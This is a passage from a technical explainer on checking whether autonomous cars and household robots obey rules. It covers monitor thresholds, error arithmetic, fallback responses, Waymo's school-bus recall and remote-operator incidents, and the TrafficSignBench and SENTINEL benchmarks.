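|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | +0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | +0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | +0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

Because the rule uses "always", its robustness is the smallest value, −0.018. The monitor reports a violation at frame 15, where the gripper has closed on the object. If the distances could be off by 0.01, frame 14 would become "uncertain", but frame 15 would still be a violation.

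The monitor's detections depend on the threshold, which Kapoor and colleagues set in two ways. The first method picks the threshold that best balances missed and false detections on a labelled set of recordings. The second, a conformal method, scores each recording by the largest distance among the frames where the predicate is really true, then chooses the threshold from these scores as in the stop-line example. With the conformal threshold and an error rate of 10%, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of detecting every true frame in a new recording, but the method does not limit false detections.

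In a test with a simulated car that had to reach a goal, the balanced threshold detected 83% of the frames in which the car was at the goal, and 87% of its detections were correct. The conformal threshold detected more of these frames (93%), but a smaller share of its detections were correct (79%). Both were correct in more than 98% of all frames, mainly because the car was away from the goal in most of them.

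Results for robot arms varied with the task. In simulation, the balanced threshold had an F1 score of 0.96 for picking up and placing an object, but only 0.59 for sorting blocks. On five recordings of real robots, it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small version of Qwen2-VL, a VLM from 2024. It got the order of the steps right in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, different steps looked too much alike. Five recordings and a comparison with one small, old model are weak evidence that the method beats VLMs in general.

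The method suits a robot's gripper better than a traffic light. An embedding summarises the whole image, and a distant lamp is only a tiny part of it. Two pictures of a junction, one with a red light and one with a green, are likely to have almost identical embeddings, so a detector would first have to crop the image to the lamp. A robustness value of −0.018 also has no physical unit, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the gripper is nearly open or firmly closed.

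### Training a fast detector with a slow model

VLMs can recognise situations that are hard to define, such as a school bus about to let children off, but they may be too slow for the yellow-light problem. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM only during training. The VLM labels every tenth frame of recorded driving as safe or unsafe according to a rule in plain language, and the next nine frames get the same label. A much smaller network then learns to reproduce these labels.

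The small network works on a short list of numbers rather than on the images. Another model, called a world model, produces this list by compressing the images from four cameras, and it learns how the list changes as the car drives. The world model can then project the scene up to 50 frames (five seconds) ahead, so the small network can evaluate the projected frames as well as the current one.

Cheng and colleagues tested LSRE in the CARLA simulator on three kinds of scene: an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, a construction zone and a stopped school bus. For comparison, they put every frame to a VLM, GPT-5-mini:

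| | LSRE | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Frames judged correctly, familiar scenes | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe frames detected, familiar scenes | 94.4% | 90.4% |
| Frames judged correctly, scenes with little training data | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe frames detected, scenes with little training data | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Typical time per decision | 9.4 ms | 2,917 ms |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 13 centimetres while LSRE makes a decision and 41 metres while GPT-5-mini does. The GPT-5-mini figure includes the time to send the images over a network, so a VLM running in the car might decide faster.

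LSRE detected more unsafe frames than the VLM in familiar scenes partly because it raised the alarm more readily. In the emergency-vehicle scenes, its scores imply that it flagged about 25% of the safe frames as unsafe, compared with about 2% for GPT-5-mini. This tendency also affects its most impressive result, an average warning time of 2.5 seconds before the hazard began. A detector that raised the alarm at the start of every clip would have the longest warning time, even though the frame-by-frame measurement counts alarms before the hazard as errors.

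Half an hour of ordinary simulated driving is a better test of false alarms. At first LSRE wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames. Cheng and colleagues then used two thresholds, so that an alarm starts only when the safety score is clearly low and ends only when the score is clearly high. This cut false alarms to 0.98% of frames.

Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. More than half of the frames in the main test were unsafe, but the share on a real road is tiny. Suppose it is 100 in every 100,000 frames. A detector that catches 94% of the unsafe frames and wrongly flags 0.98% of the rest would raise 94 correct alarms and 979 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct, which may be acceptable if the vehicle only slows down slightly, but not if it makes an emergency stop.

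Like Dagda and colleagues' VLA, LSRE can learn the VLM's mistakes. Engineers can't read the rule it has learned. LSRE needs new labels and more training for a new rule, whereas Hoxha and colleagues' monitors accept a new formula if it uses quantities they already predict.

### How errors combine

Applying a rule usually requires several predicates to be right at once. For the red-arrow rule, the car has to find the signal, read its colour, read its shape and match it to the lane. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). With ten such predicates, this falls to about 82%.

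Dependence between the errors changes this result little. In the worst case, the four predicates are never wrong at the same time, and all four are right 92% of the time. This rises to 98% in the best case, where they always fail together, for example in thick fog. The engineer needs each predicate to be right 99.5% of the time to be sure of 98% overall without knowing how the errors are related.

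Splitting the error allowance this way requires a larger margin when a rule covers many moments. When Hoxha and colleagues divided it among all the predictions needed for the 1.6-second rule, the margin rose from 1.91 to 5.49, and the share of moments certified as safe fell from 85.5% to 46.4%. Their own method avoids the split by giving each scene a single score, based on the largest error that could affect the rule.

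Dependence between errors matters far more when the engineer relies on repeated observations to correct them. Suppose a detector misses 1% of red lights in any one frame, and the car runs the light only if the detector misses it in three frames in a row. The chance of that is 0.01³, or one in a million, if the misses are independent, but it is still close to 1% if one dim lamp causes all of them, as may have happened in Dallas.

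A shared cause dominates the result even when it accounts for few of the misses. Suppose a tenth of the misses come from lamps that are too dim to detect in any frame, and the rest are random. Then one red light in a thousand is missed in all three frames, which is a thousand times the rate calculated by assuming independent errors.

The same caution applies to a second sensor. Two cameras that each miss 1% of red lights would both miss only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but glare can blind both at once. An engineer can use recordings to measure how often both fail. Suppose each camera misses 1,000 of the same 100,000 red lights. If their errors were independent, both would miss about ten of the same lights. If both actually miss 300, the second camera catches only 70% of the lights the first one misses, not 99%. A map that lists the signal fails for different reasons, so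 it can reveal many of the lights that both cameras miss.

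## Responding when a check fails or gives no answer

When the cameras cannot find a signal listed on the map, or a check predicts a violation, the car has to act, usually within a few seconds. Stopping is sometimes the wrong response in both cases, even though it is the obvious one.

### What the car can do

| Response | What it costs | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | the program must find another action | the car is already halfway across a junction |
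| Modify the action | a second check, since the new action may break another rule | the car swerves into a gap that the program has not checked |
| Slow down | a few seconds | fast traffic is close behind, or the rule requires a full stop |
| Stop in a safe place | the trip, and perhaps a lane | there is no safe place in reach, and the car stops on a crossing |
| Look again | a fraction of a second per image | the car passes the last point at which it could have braked |
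| Ask a person | several seconds and a worker's time | the answer is wrong or late |

These responses work best in combination. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 60 metres from a stop line when its check returns no answer. With the half-second delay used earlier, it needs 39 metres to stop, so it has 1.5 seconds to look again before it must begin stopping. If it immediately brakes to 30 km/h, it has about 4.7 seconds, because it needs only 16 metres to stop from the lower speed. That may be long enough to ask a person, which is rarely possible at full speed.

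Blocking an action can cause harm when doing nothing is unsafe. If a household robot lights a stove and its safety check then blocks every further action, the stove stays on. RoboSafe therefore inserts missing steps as well as blocking unsafe ones.

Stopping can also create a hazard. On 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo robotaxi stopped across a road partway through a U-turn, blocking an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, then climbed in and drove it into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

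A car should fall back to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", which typically means pulling off to the side of the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-car companies, objects that this assumes the car can get there without help. The car is more likely to manage this if the check runs earlier. If it enters a junction or starts a U-turn only when it has room to finish, it will seldom have to stop in the middle of one.

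### Kept, broken or unknown

A check with only two verdicts must report a rule as either kept or broken even when the case is doubtful, so it can pass vacuously when a van hides a school bus's lamps. The verdict therefore needs a third value, "unknown", just as individual predicates do.

An unknown predicate doesn't always make the verdict unknown. Here is the rule "if the bus's signals are on, the car stays stopped":

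| The signals are on | The car stays stopped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| true | yes | kept |
| true | no | broken |
| unknown | yes | kept |
| unknown | no | unknown |
| false | yes or no | kept |

A car already waiting at a signal complies regardless of what the signal shows. It needs to determine the signal's state only before it moves off, so it can keep checking for as long as waiting is safe.

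For a moving car, the engineer has to choose a default. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 encounters with a standing school bus in which the verdict is "unknown", and the bus's signals are on in 500 of them. A needless stop costs 1 point and an illegal pass costs 200. A second look costs 0.1 points and settles 80% of cases, always correctly. A question to a person costs 0.2 points, and 2% of the answers are wrong. All these numbers are invented, but they show how the choices compare:

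| Default for "unknown" | Needless stops | Illegal passes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Stop and wait | 9,500 | 0 | 9,500 |
| Ask a person | 190 | 10 | 4,190 |
| Look again, then stop and wait | 1,900 | 0 | 2,900 |
| Look again, then ask a person | 38 | 2 | 1,838 |

Driving on is by far the worst default, even though it would be lawful 95% of the time. With these losses, stopping is better than driving on whenever the chance that the signals are on exceeds 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

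The choice between the last two rows is closer. Asking a person avoids almost all the needless stops but lets two cars pass a bus illegally. The penalty for an illegal pass is 200 points here, and waiting becomes the better choice if it rises above 731. Setting that penalty is not a purely technical decision, because children may be crossing in front of the bus.

### When many cars ask at once

The table covers each encounter separately, but a single event can affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and late replies added to the congestion.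 Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars. If each answer takes 20 seconds, they can answer 210 questions a minute. That is more than enough if every car asks once an hour, which comes to 50 questions a minute. But if 1,000 cars ask at once, the last one waits nearly five minutes.

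Some of the stranded robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts. This changes the default response to one kind of "unknown" result, a traffic light that appears dark. If the district has no power, the light is probably dead, so the car can treat the junction as a four-way stop without asking for confirmation. If the district has power, the car should be more cautious because the camera may be failing to read a working light, as may have happened in Dallas.

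During the outage, Waymo also responded across its whole fleet by pausing the service, having the cars pull over and bringing them back to their depots in waves.

### Two duties at one school bus

Waymo had built a feature to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In autumn 2025, that feature made some of the cars drive past stopped school buses.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, covers the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to Waymo, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car on to clear the way while the signals were still active.

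In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the school bus's stop arm had folded in. In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

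Unlike a missed red light, this failure was a mistake in the order of the duties. The cars had yielded, so the software had evidently recognised that the bus required them to. A monitor using the same predicates could have reported the violation, because the trigger was true and the cars moved anyway.

The wrong order may have been there for some time without doing harm. The feature for priority vehicles predated the software release of 20 August 2025, but the fault appeared only with that release, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, the software more often wrongly classified a car as being in the way. An engineer who alters a prediction module should therefore retest every pair of rules whose triggers depend on it, even if the rules themselves have not changed.

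Waymo's repair, which reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, stops the software from putting "don't impede" above "stay stopped for the bus". That settles this conflict, but a bare ranking of the two duties gives no help when an ambulance comes up behind the waiting car. The formula for the school-bus rule had one condition against passing the bus and another against moving at all, and an engineer can rank them separately:

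1. Do not hit anyone.
2. Do not pass the bus until its signals are off.
3. Make way for an emergency vehicle.
4. Stay stationary until the bus's signals are off.
5. Do not hold up buses or other traffic.

Under this ranking, the car may edge towards the kerb to let the ambulance through but may not pass the bus, and it stays still if the only problem is that it is in the way. A lawyer would have to confirm the order of the third and fourth duties for each state.

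Excluding school buses with active signals from the definition of "impeding" could also have prevented the original fault. A car waiting for a school bus that is loading children is not impeding it, because the bus is meant to stay stopped. With this exception, the two duties would not conflict over that bus. The ranking is still needed for other vehicles, which the recall notice also mentions.

### A wrong answer from a person

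On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the repair, one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, the bus was stopped in the right westbound lane of an undivided road with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

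The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan. While it waited for an answer, a fourth car passed the bus. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed. A total of six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

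The worker wrongly told the rule check that the condition for stopping was not met, so the rule was vacuously satisfied. Waymo's November repair could not have prevented this, because a duty to stay stopped has no effect, whatever its priority, if the program's inputs indicate no reason to stop. Copying other drivers would not have helped either, since four of them had already broken the law.

The wording of the question may have made an error more likely. It combines two predicates, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" could mean that either one is false. Two separate questions would show which fact the worker disputed. The program could then flag a contradiction if the worker said the vehicle was not a school bus but the detector was 99% confident that it was. The worker also needs a "can't tell" option, because otherwise an unsure worker has to guess,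 and the program replaces its "unknown" with that guess.

### What the worker can see

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), remote workers can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, view a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and rewind the recordings. Rewinding matters for a school bus because its lamps flash. When the check concerns a school bus, an engineer could have the program automatically play a few seconds of video, enlarged around the lamps and stop arm, so the worker does not have to search for them.

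The 3D picture can help a worker, but it probably leaves out the stop arm if the car has failed to detect it. A worker who relies on the picture will then repeat the car's mistake. A worker who sees only the video gives a more independent answer. The companies describe different practices in letters published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A Motional car sends a proposed plan, which the worker can approve or replace. Approving a plan is quick, but proposing one encourages the worker to agree more than an open question would.

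Waymo also explains in its letter that it measures its workers on correctness and handling time, and withdraws a worker's certification immediately after a mistake. Measuring handling time rewards fast answers, but there is little reason to hurry when a car is already stopped safely behind a bus.

Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor late pictures seems likely to explain the worker's part in the Austin case, though Markey's report reasonably raises both possibilities. The worker was in Michigan, and Waymo's workers without US licences are in the Philippines. The typical delay from Waymo's American centres is 150 milliseconds, too short to hide a stop arm that stayed out throughout.

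### When a person may overrule the detector

Every company in Markey's investigation said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. According to the report, the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances, because the car followed the advice and broke the law.

The assurance is more convincing for suggested paths than for answers to factual questions. If a worker suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it, the car has its own evidence and can refuse. Waymo describes a case in which its car delayed a suggested manoeuvre for this reason. But a car asks for a fact because its own evidence is weak, so it has less reason to reject the answer. Refusing unsafe paths also does more to prevent collisions than to prevent traffic violations, since a car can pass a school bus illegally without coming near anyone.

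The program can weigh the worker's answer against the detector's instead of simply accepting it. Suppose the detector gives a 90% chance that the bus's signals are on, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the worker is right 98% of the time. A "No" divides the odds by 49:

*new odds* = 9 / 49 ≈ 0.18, a chance of about 16%

With the costs in the earlier table, the car should wait whenever the chance exceeds 0.5%, so it should stay where it is. A second "No" would divide the odds by 49 again and reduce the chance to 0.4%, just low enough for the car to go. This calculation assumes that the two workers' errors are independent, which they may not be if both watch the same blurred video. With these numbers, a single "No" is enough only if the car's own estimate was below about 20%.

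The car can obey a "Yes" without this test, just as it can obey an unconfirmed sign that adds a restriction, because the worst result is a needless wait. The car also needs a fallback if the answers never agree, such as turning round or waiting until the bus drives away.

Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but reported in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. Remote driving could clear a blocked ambulance route faster than a police officer can. But the rule check should keep running while a person drives, since the person may also miss a school bus's stop arm.

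All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help, so no one outside them can say how often any of this matters. Waymo reported that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a worker answers.

### After the repair

After documenting 19 illegal passes of school buses, Austin's school district asked for a simpler response, that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school pickup and drop-off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo had refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, arguing that its cars were already safer around school buses than human drivers. The district's request would suspend service for several hours a day, but it is the only response that works without knowing what is wrong.

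The violations continued after the November repair. CBS News counted at least four by the time the NTSB opened its investigation, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March 2026.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier repair was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the repair. Bot Mutiny's blog post on the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), reports that the total number of incidents is confidential.

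Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. These statements could both be true despite the later incidents, which may have happened mostly before April. A car can also pass a bus without getting a citation, as in the first known case.

Nobody has established what caused the later incidents, and opening a query does not mean the repair failed. The software may still rank the duties wrongly in some situations, the cameras may have missed the signals, or other workers may have given wrong answers. To tell these faults apart, an investigator needs a log of each predicate's value at every moment of the encounter and whether that value came from a sensor, a map or a person. The log must also record which duty the software ranked highest when the car moved off.

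## Measuring whether the whole system obeys the rules

A log can explain a violation after it happens. To find the same faults earlier, engineers can test the parts of the system separately and then together, in roughly this order:

| Test | What the engineer does | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates against the truth | compares each predicate with labels from people or a simulator | how often "the signal for my lane is red" is wrong, and at what distance | whether the errors lead to violations |
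| Rule logic with perfect inputs | gives the formula correct values | mistakes in the formula, such as an "eventually" with no deadline | all perception errors |
| Rule logic with injected errors | deletes or changes some correct values on purpose | which perception errors turn into violations | errors the engineer did not think of |
| Closed-loop simulation | lets the car drive and react | problems the car creates by its own earlier actions | conditions missing from the simulator |
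| Road driving | records real encounters | dim lamps, power cuts and wrong answers from remote workers | rare failures, unless the car drives a great deal |

The early tests need few resources and make later failures easier to trace. If a car runs a red light in simulation, the cause could be the formula, the detector or the planner. An engineer who has already tested the formula with perfect inputs can probably rule out the formula. Liu and colleagues combined two of these tests by simulating Autoware in a closed loop with perfect inputs, so camera errors could not have caused the failures they found.

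Engineers seem to skip injecting errors more easily than the other steps, although this test can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in a detector's recall. Suppose a detector finds the red light in 98% of images, and the program drops a light only after three misses in a row. An engineer replays 1,000 approaches of 72 images each and deletes the red light from 2% of the images. If the deletions are random, the program drops the light in about one approach in 2,000. If the engineer instead deletes the light from every image in 20 of the approaches, as might happen with a dim lamp, the program drops it in all 20. Recall is 98% in both cases. The injected errors should therefore match the pattern of the detector's real misses as well as their frequency.

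Only driving on the road can confirm that a repair worked. For example, Engadget reported that most of the school-bus incidents in NHTSA's query about Waymo happened after the company's fix.

### Scenes that tempt the car to break a rule

Ordinary driving is a weak test of most rules. A car that ignores speed limits will pass if the limit matches its usual speed, and a car that never yields will pass if nobody is coming. *TrafficSignBench*, published in September 2026, avoids this problem by building each scene around one sign.

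The benchmark covers 34 signs from the Russian traffic code, each with a program that detects violations in a simulator called MetaDrive. Some of the signs only end a restriction or repeat another sign's meaning, which leaves 29 types of scenario:

| Group | Types | How a scene tests the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 6 | a line of cars on the main road sets off just as the car reaches the junction |
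| Speed | 4 | the car has to change its speed to comply |
| Obstacles | 8 | something blocks the lane, or the lane is reserved for buses or bicycles |
| Routing | 11 | the shortest way to the destination is forbidden, but a longer lawful route exists |

Each type uses 100 pieces of the Moscow road map, 80 for training and 20 for testing. Each piece has ten variations, which differ in details such as the starting lane, the speed and the amount of traffic. That gives 200 test scenes per type and 5,800 across all types.

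The main score counts a run as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Without the destination requirement, a car that crashes or gets stuck before the sign would count as compliant because it never broke the rule, which is another kind of vacuous pass.

The eight standard planners obeyed the sign and arrived in 2.9–9.0% of cases. These are some of the results:

| Planner | Reached destination | Collided | Driving score | Obeyed and arrived |
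|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, hand-written rules for following traffic | 66.4% | 21.0% | 35.7 | 7.2% |
| CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 21.0% | 39.6 | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2, trained by imitation | 56.1% | 43.3% | 28.6 | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned on lawful driving | 74.8% | 12.0% | 74.2 | 72.3% |
| CaRL, with the rule imposed from outside | 81.3% | 13.0% | 80.9 | 80.0% |

The researchers added constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, to all eight planners to produce examples of lawful driving. They ran these versions on every training scene and kept up to two of the best successful drives from each. They then trained PlanT-2 on these drives and gave it a memory for the current sign, so that a restriction would still apply after the car had passed the sign.

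Adding the constraints raised CaRL from 2.9% to 80.0% without changing the model. This supports keeping the rule check separate from the driving model. However, the constrained planners had direct access to the rule being tested in each scene, which a car on the road would not have.

### Why ordinary scores missed the problem

The fine-tuned PlanT-2 usually obeyed the sign and CaRL almost never did, but their arrival rates don't show this difference because both reached their destinations almost equally often. In the routing scenes, breaking the rule even makes it easier to arrive. Among the standard planners, CaRL had the highest driving score but the lowest score for both obeying the rule and arriving.

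The researchers ranked the eight standard planners and the fine-tuned one by each measure and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and −1 means they have opposite orders. The driving score had a correlation of −0.20 with the main score, and the arrival rate had −0.23. The collision rate was a much better guide, with a correlation of −0.93, meaning that planners that collided less tended to obey the rules more. For routing signs, the collision rate had almost no correlation with obedience (0.07), probably because a car can take a forbidden turn without hitting anyone. These correlations are rough, since five of the nine planners are versions of IDM and six of the nine scored zero on routing.

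Even when the collision rate ranks planners correctly, it is a poor measure of how often they obey the rules. The standard planner with the fewest collisions obeyed the rules and reached its destination only 9% of the time.

The fine-tuned planner mostly failed in a different way, by obeying the sign's rule but not arriving. This happened in 24.7% of all test scenes, while it broke the rule in 3.4%. Its compliance rate was therefore 96.6%, which could be misleading if many cars got stuck before they had a chance to break the rule. Getting stuck seems to have made little difference to the rate, because about 96% of the cars that arrived had also obeyed. Compliance was lowest, at about 81%, for crosswalks and roundabouts, where the right action depends on what other people do.

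### Removing the sign's identity

A planner could also score well by driving more cautiously everywhere, without using the signs. To test this, the researchers replayed 580 of the scenes with the sign's identity removed, so that the planner received only an unnamed object beside the road. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%:

| Group | Compliance with sign identity | Compliance without it |
|---|---|---|
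| Priority | 71.4% | 18.5% |
| Speed | 98.8% | 18.8% |
| Obstacles | 89.4% | 11.9% |
| Routing | 98.2% | 50.9% |

The fine-tuned planner had clearly learned to use the signs. The gap between the 90.3% and the 96.6% for the full test is larger than chance would normally explain, so the drop between the paired runs is more reliable than either figure alone.

The simulator in *TrafficSignBench* gives every planner the type and value of each sign as data, so the benchmark does not test recognition. A planner could score 100% and still fail on the road because its camera misses a faded sign.

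The experiment without sign identity allows a rough estimate of how much recognition errors would reduce compliance. Lu and colleagues' detector found and correctly read 88.9% of the signs in a set of Chinese street images. If the planner complied with those signs 90.3% of the time and with the rest 28.9% of the time, it would comply about 83% of the time overall. The true figure could be higher because a moving car gets many chances to read a sign, or lower because misreading a "30" as "80" may be worse than being unable to read the sign.

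The benchmark also excludes signs that apply only at certain hours or to certain vehicles, and it doesn't systematically combine rules. So it can't show whether a car would leave a bus lane when the restriction starts at 17:00, or what the car would do if an ambulance came up behind it while it was stopped for a school bus.

### Testing household robots at three levels

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, test language models that control simulated household robots. They check each model at three levels to find where it goes wrong:

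- *Meaning*: the model translates a safety rule into temporal logic, and a program checks whether the formula is logically equivalent to one that experts prepared.
- *Plan*: the model writes a list of subgoals, and a program checks their order against the rules before the robot moves.
- *Trajectory*: the robot acts in a simulator, and a program checks the states that result.

At the third level, the robot attempts each task five times because the same prompt can produce different actions. The program merges the attempts into a tree that branches wherever they diverge, then tests whether the rule holds on every branch. Merging saves time because the program checks the shared steps only once.

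| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans both safe and successful | Runs both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |

DeepSeek V3.1 translated the most rules correctly and wrote the best plans, but only 15% of its runs were both safe and successful. An engineer who tested only the plans would have chosen it over GPT-5.5, which did more than three times as well in the simulator. Zhan and colleagues attribute many of the failures to details that a plan leaves out, such as the exact coordinates where the robot puts something down. For example, a plan to place a phone on a counter may be safe, but the robot may then place it next to water. Some of the drop may also come from differences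 in the trajectory tests, which used another simulator and more scenes.

Some kinds of rule were much harder for the models to translate than others. GPT-5, an earlier model than the one in the table, correctly translated 99% of the rules about order, such as turning an appliance off after use, but only 37% of the rules that forbid a state. Among rules that forbid a state, conditional ones such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby" were harder than outright bans, because the model has to identify the trigger and connect it to the right objects.

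Some robots avoided violations mainly by getting little done. With Gemma 3 27B, a VLM, 77.3% of runs were free of violations, but the robot completed its task in only 30.5% of runs and completed it without a violation in 15.6%. Safety and success need a joint score for the same reason as in *TrafficSignBench*.

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the logical check. As the judge, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly labelled 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or identifying the wrong part as unsafe. This is a reason to be cautious about the results for *SafeMind* and GuardAD, which used older models as judges. If those judges had the same weakness, both results would understate the number of unsafe actions.

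The logical check also gave the robot more useful feedback than the judge did. When a robot could revise its behaviour up to three times, examples of violations from the logical check raised the share of safe and successful runs by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 8.5 points for the judge's comments.

*SENTINEL* can test only the rules that its simulators can represent. The simulators do not model heat exposure or soft materials in enough detail. They also do not keep accurate time, so *SENTINEL* can check that an oven is eventually turned off, but not that this happens within ten minutes. The ambulance rule has the same loophole.

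Recognition is again largely untested, because every model starts with a list of the objects in the scene, including their coordinates and whether they are open or closed. VLMs also receive a camera image after each step, but they do not have to find a fork in the microwave from the image alone. Five attempts are also too few to catch occasional mistakes reliably. A robot that breaks a rule in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of not breaking it in any of the five.

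### How many encounters are enough

The same arithmetic shows how much testing a car needs. If a car breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Any higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

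| Encounters without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | about 7% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Even though Autoware decided correctly in all 40 simulated approaches to a traffic light, it could therefore still decide wrongly in about 7% of such approaches. Running each approach three times barely lowers that figure because the repeats are so similar.

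Showing that a car breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 encounters with no violations. With one violation, the same claim takes about 47,000 encounters, and with two, about 63,000. The engineer should fix the length of the test in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the upper bound on the violation rate too low.

Even if cars run only 1 in 10,000 red lights, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each meet 50 red lights a day will still run about 15 of them every day.

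A perfect score on a small number of scenes can be misleading. In the *TrafficSignBench* experiment that removed the sign's identity, the fine-tuned planner complied in all 20 crosswalk scenes, both with and without the identity. With no violations in 20 scenes, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 14%. On the full set of 200 crosswalk scenes, however, the planner broke the rule about 19% of the time. Such a bound should be too low in at most one test out of 20, so the benchmark may have counted compliance differently in the two experiments, or the 20 scenes may have been unusually easy.

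The calculation also requires independent encounters. Suppose a car passes through 300 junctions 100 times each without a violation. If its success depends entirely on the junction, because each junction's lamp is readable either every time or never, these 30,000 encounters count as only 300 independent ones. The upper bound on the violation rate is then 1% instead of 0.01%. Driving through more junctions would help far more than repeating the same ones.

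Some rules apply too rarely to test this way. A fleet of 100 cars that each meet 50 red lights a day could collect 30,000 encounters in six days. If each car meets a school bus with active signals once a week, the same fleet would need almost six years to collect that many. New software can also make earlier encounters irrelevant, as Waymo's August 2025 release did for school buses. Engineers therefore have to rely on simulation for rare situations, even though it leaves out some of the conditions that make those situations difficult.

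The count of encounters also has to come from outside the perception module, because the car can't count the red lights it misses.

### The inquiry into Teslas at red lights

Official evidence from the road has a related problem, because it usually starts with complaints and crashes instead of a count of all encounters. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, PE25012, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives the car while a human supervises. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the inquiry covers 2.88 million vehicles. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In some incidents, cars entered lanes for oncoming traffic.

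The red-light evidence consists of 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports. Some people complained that the car did not stop fully or did not stay stopped, and others that it displayed the wrong signal colour. In at least some of the reported crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction on red. NHTSA has not established the cause, but the car may have detected the red light and then stopped detecting it, or it may have followed a green light meant for another lane.

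According to NHTSA, several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A large number of encounters gives false confidence in a case like this, because thousands of successful stops elsewhere would have revealed little about the risk at that junction.

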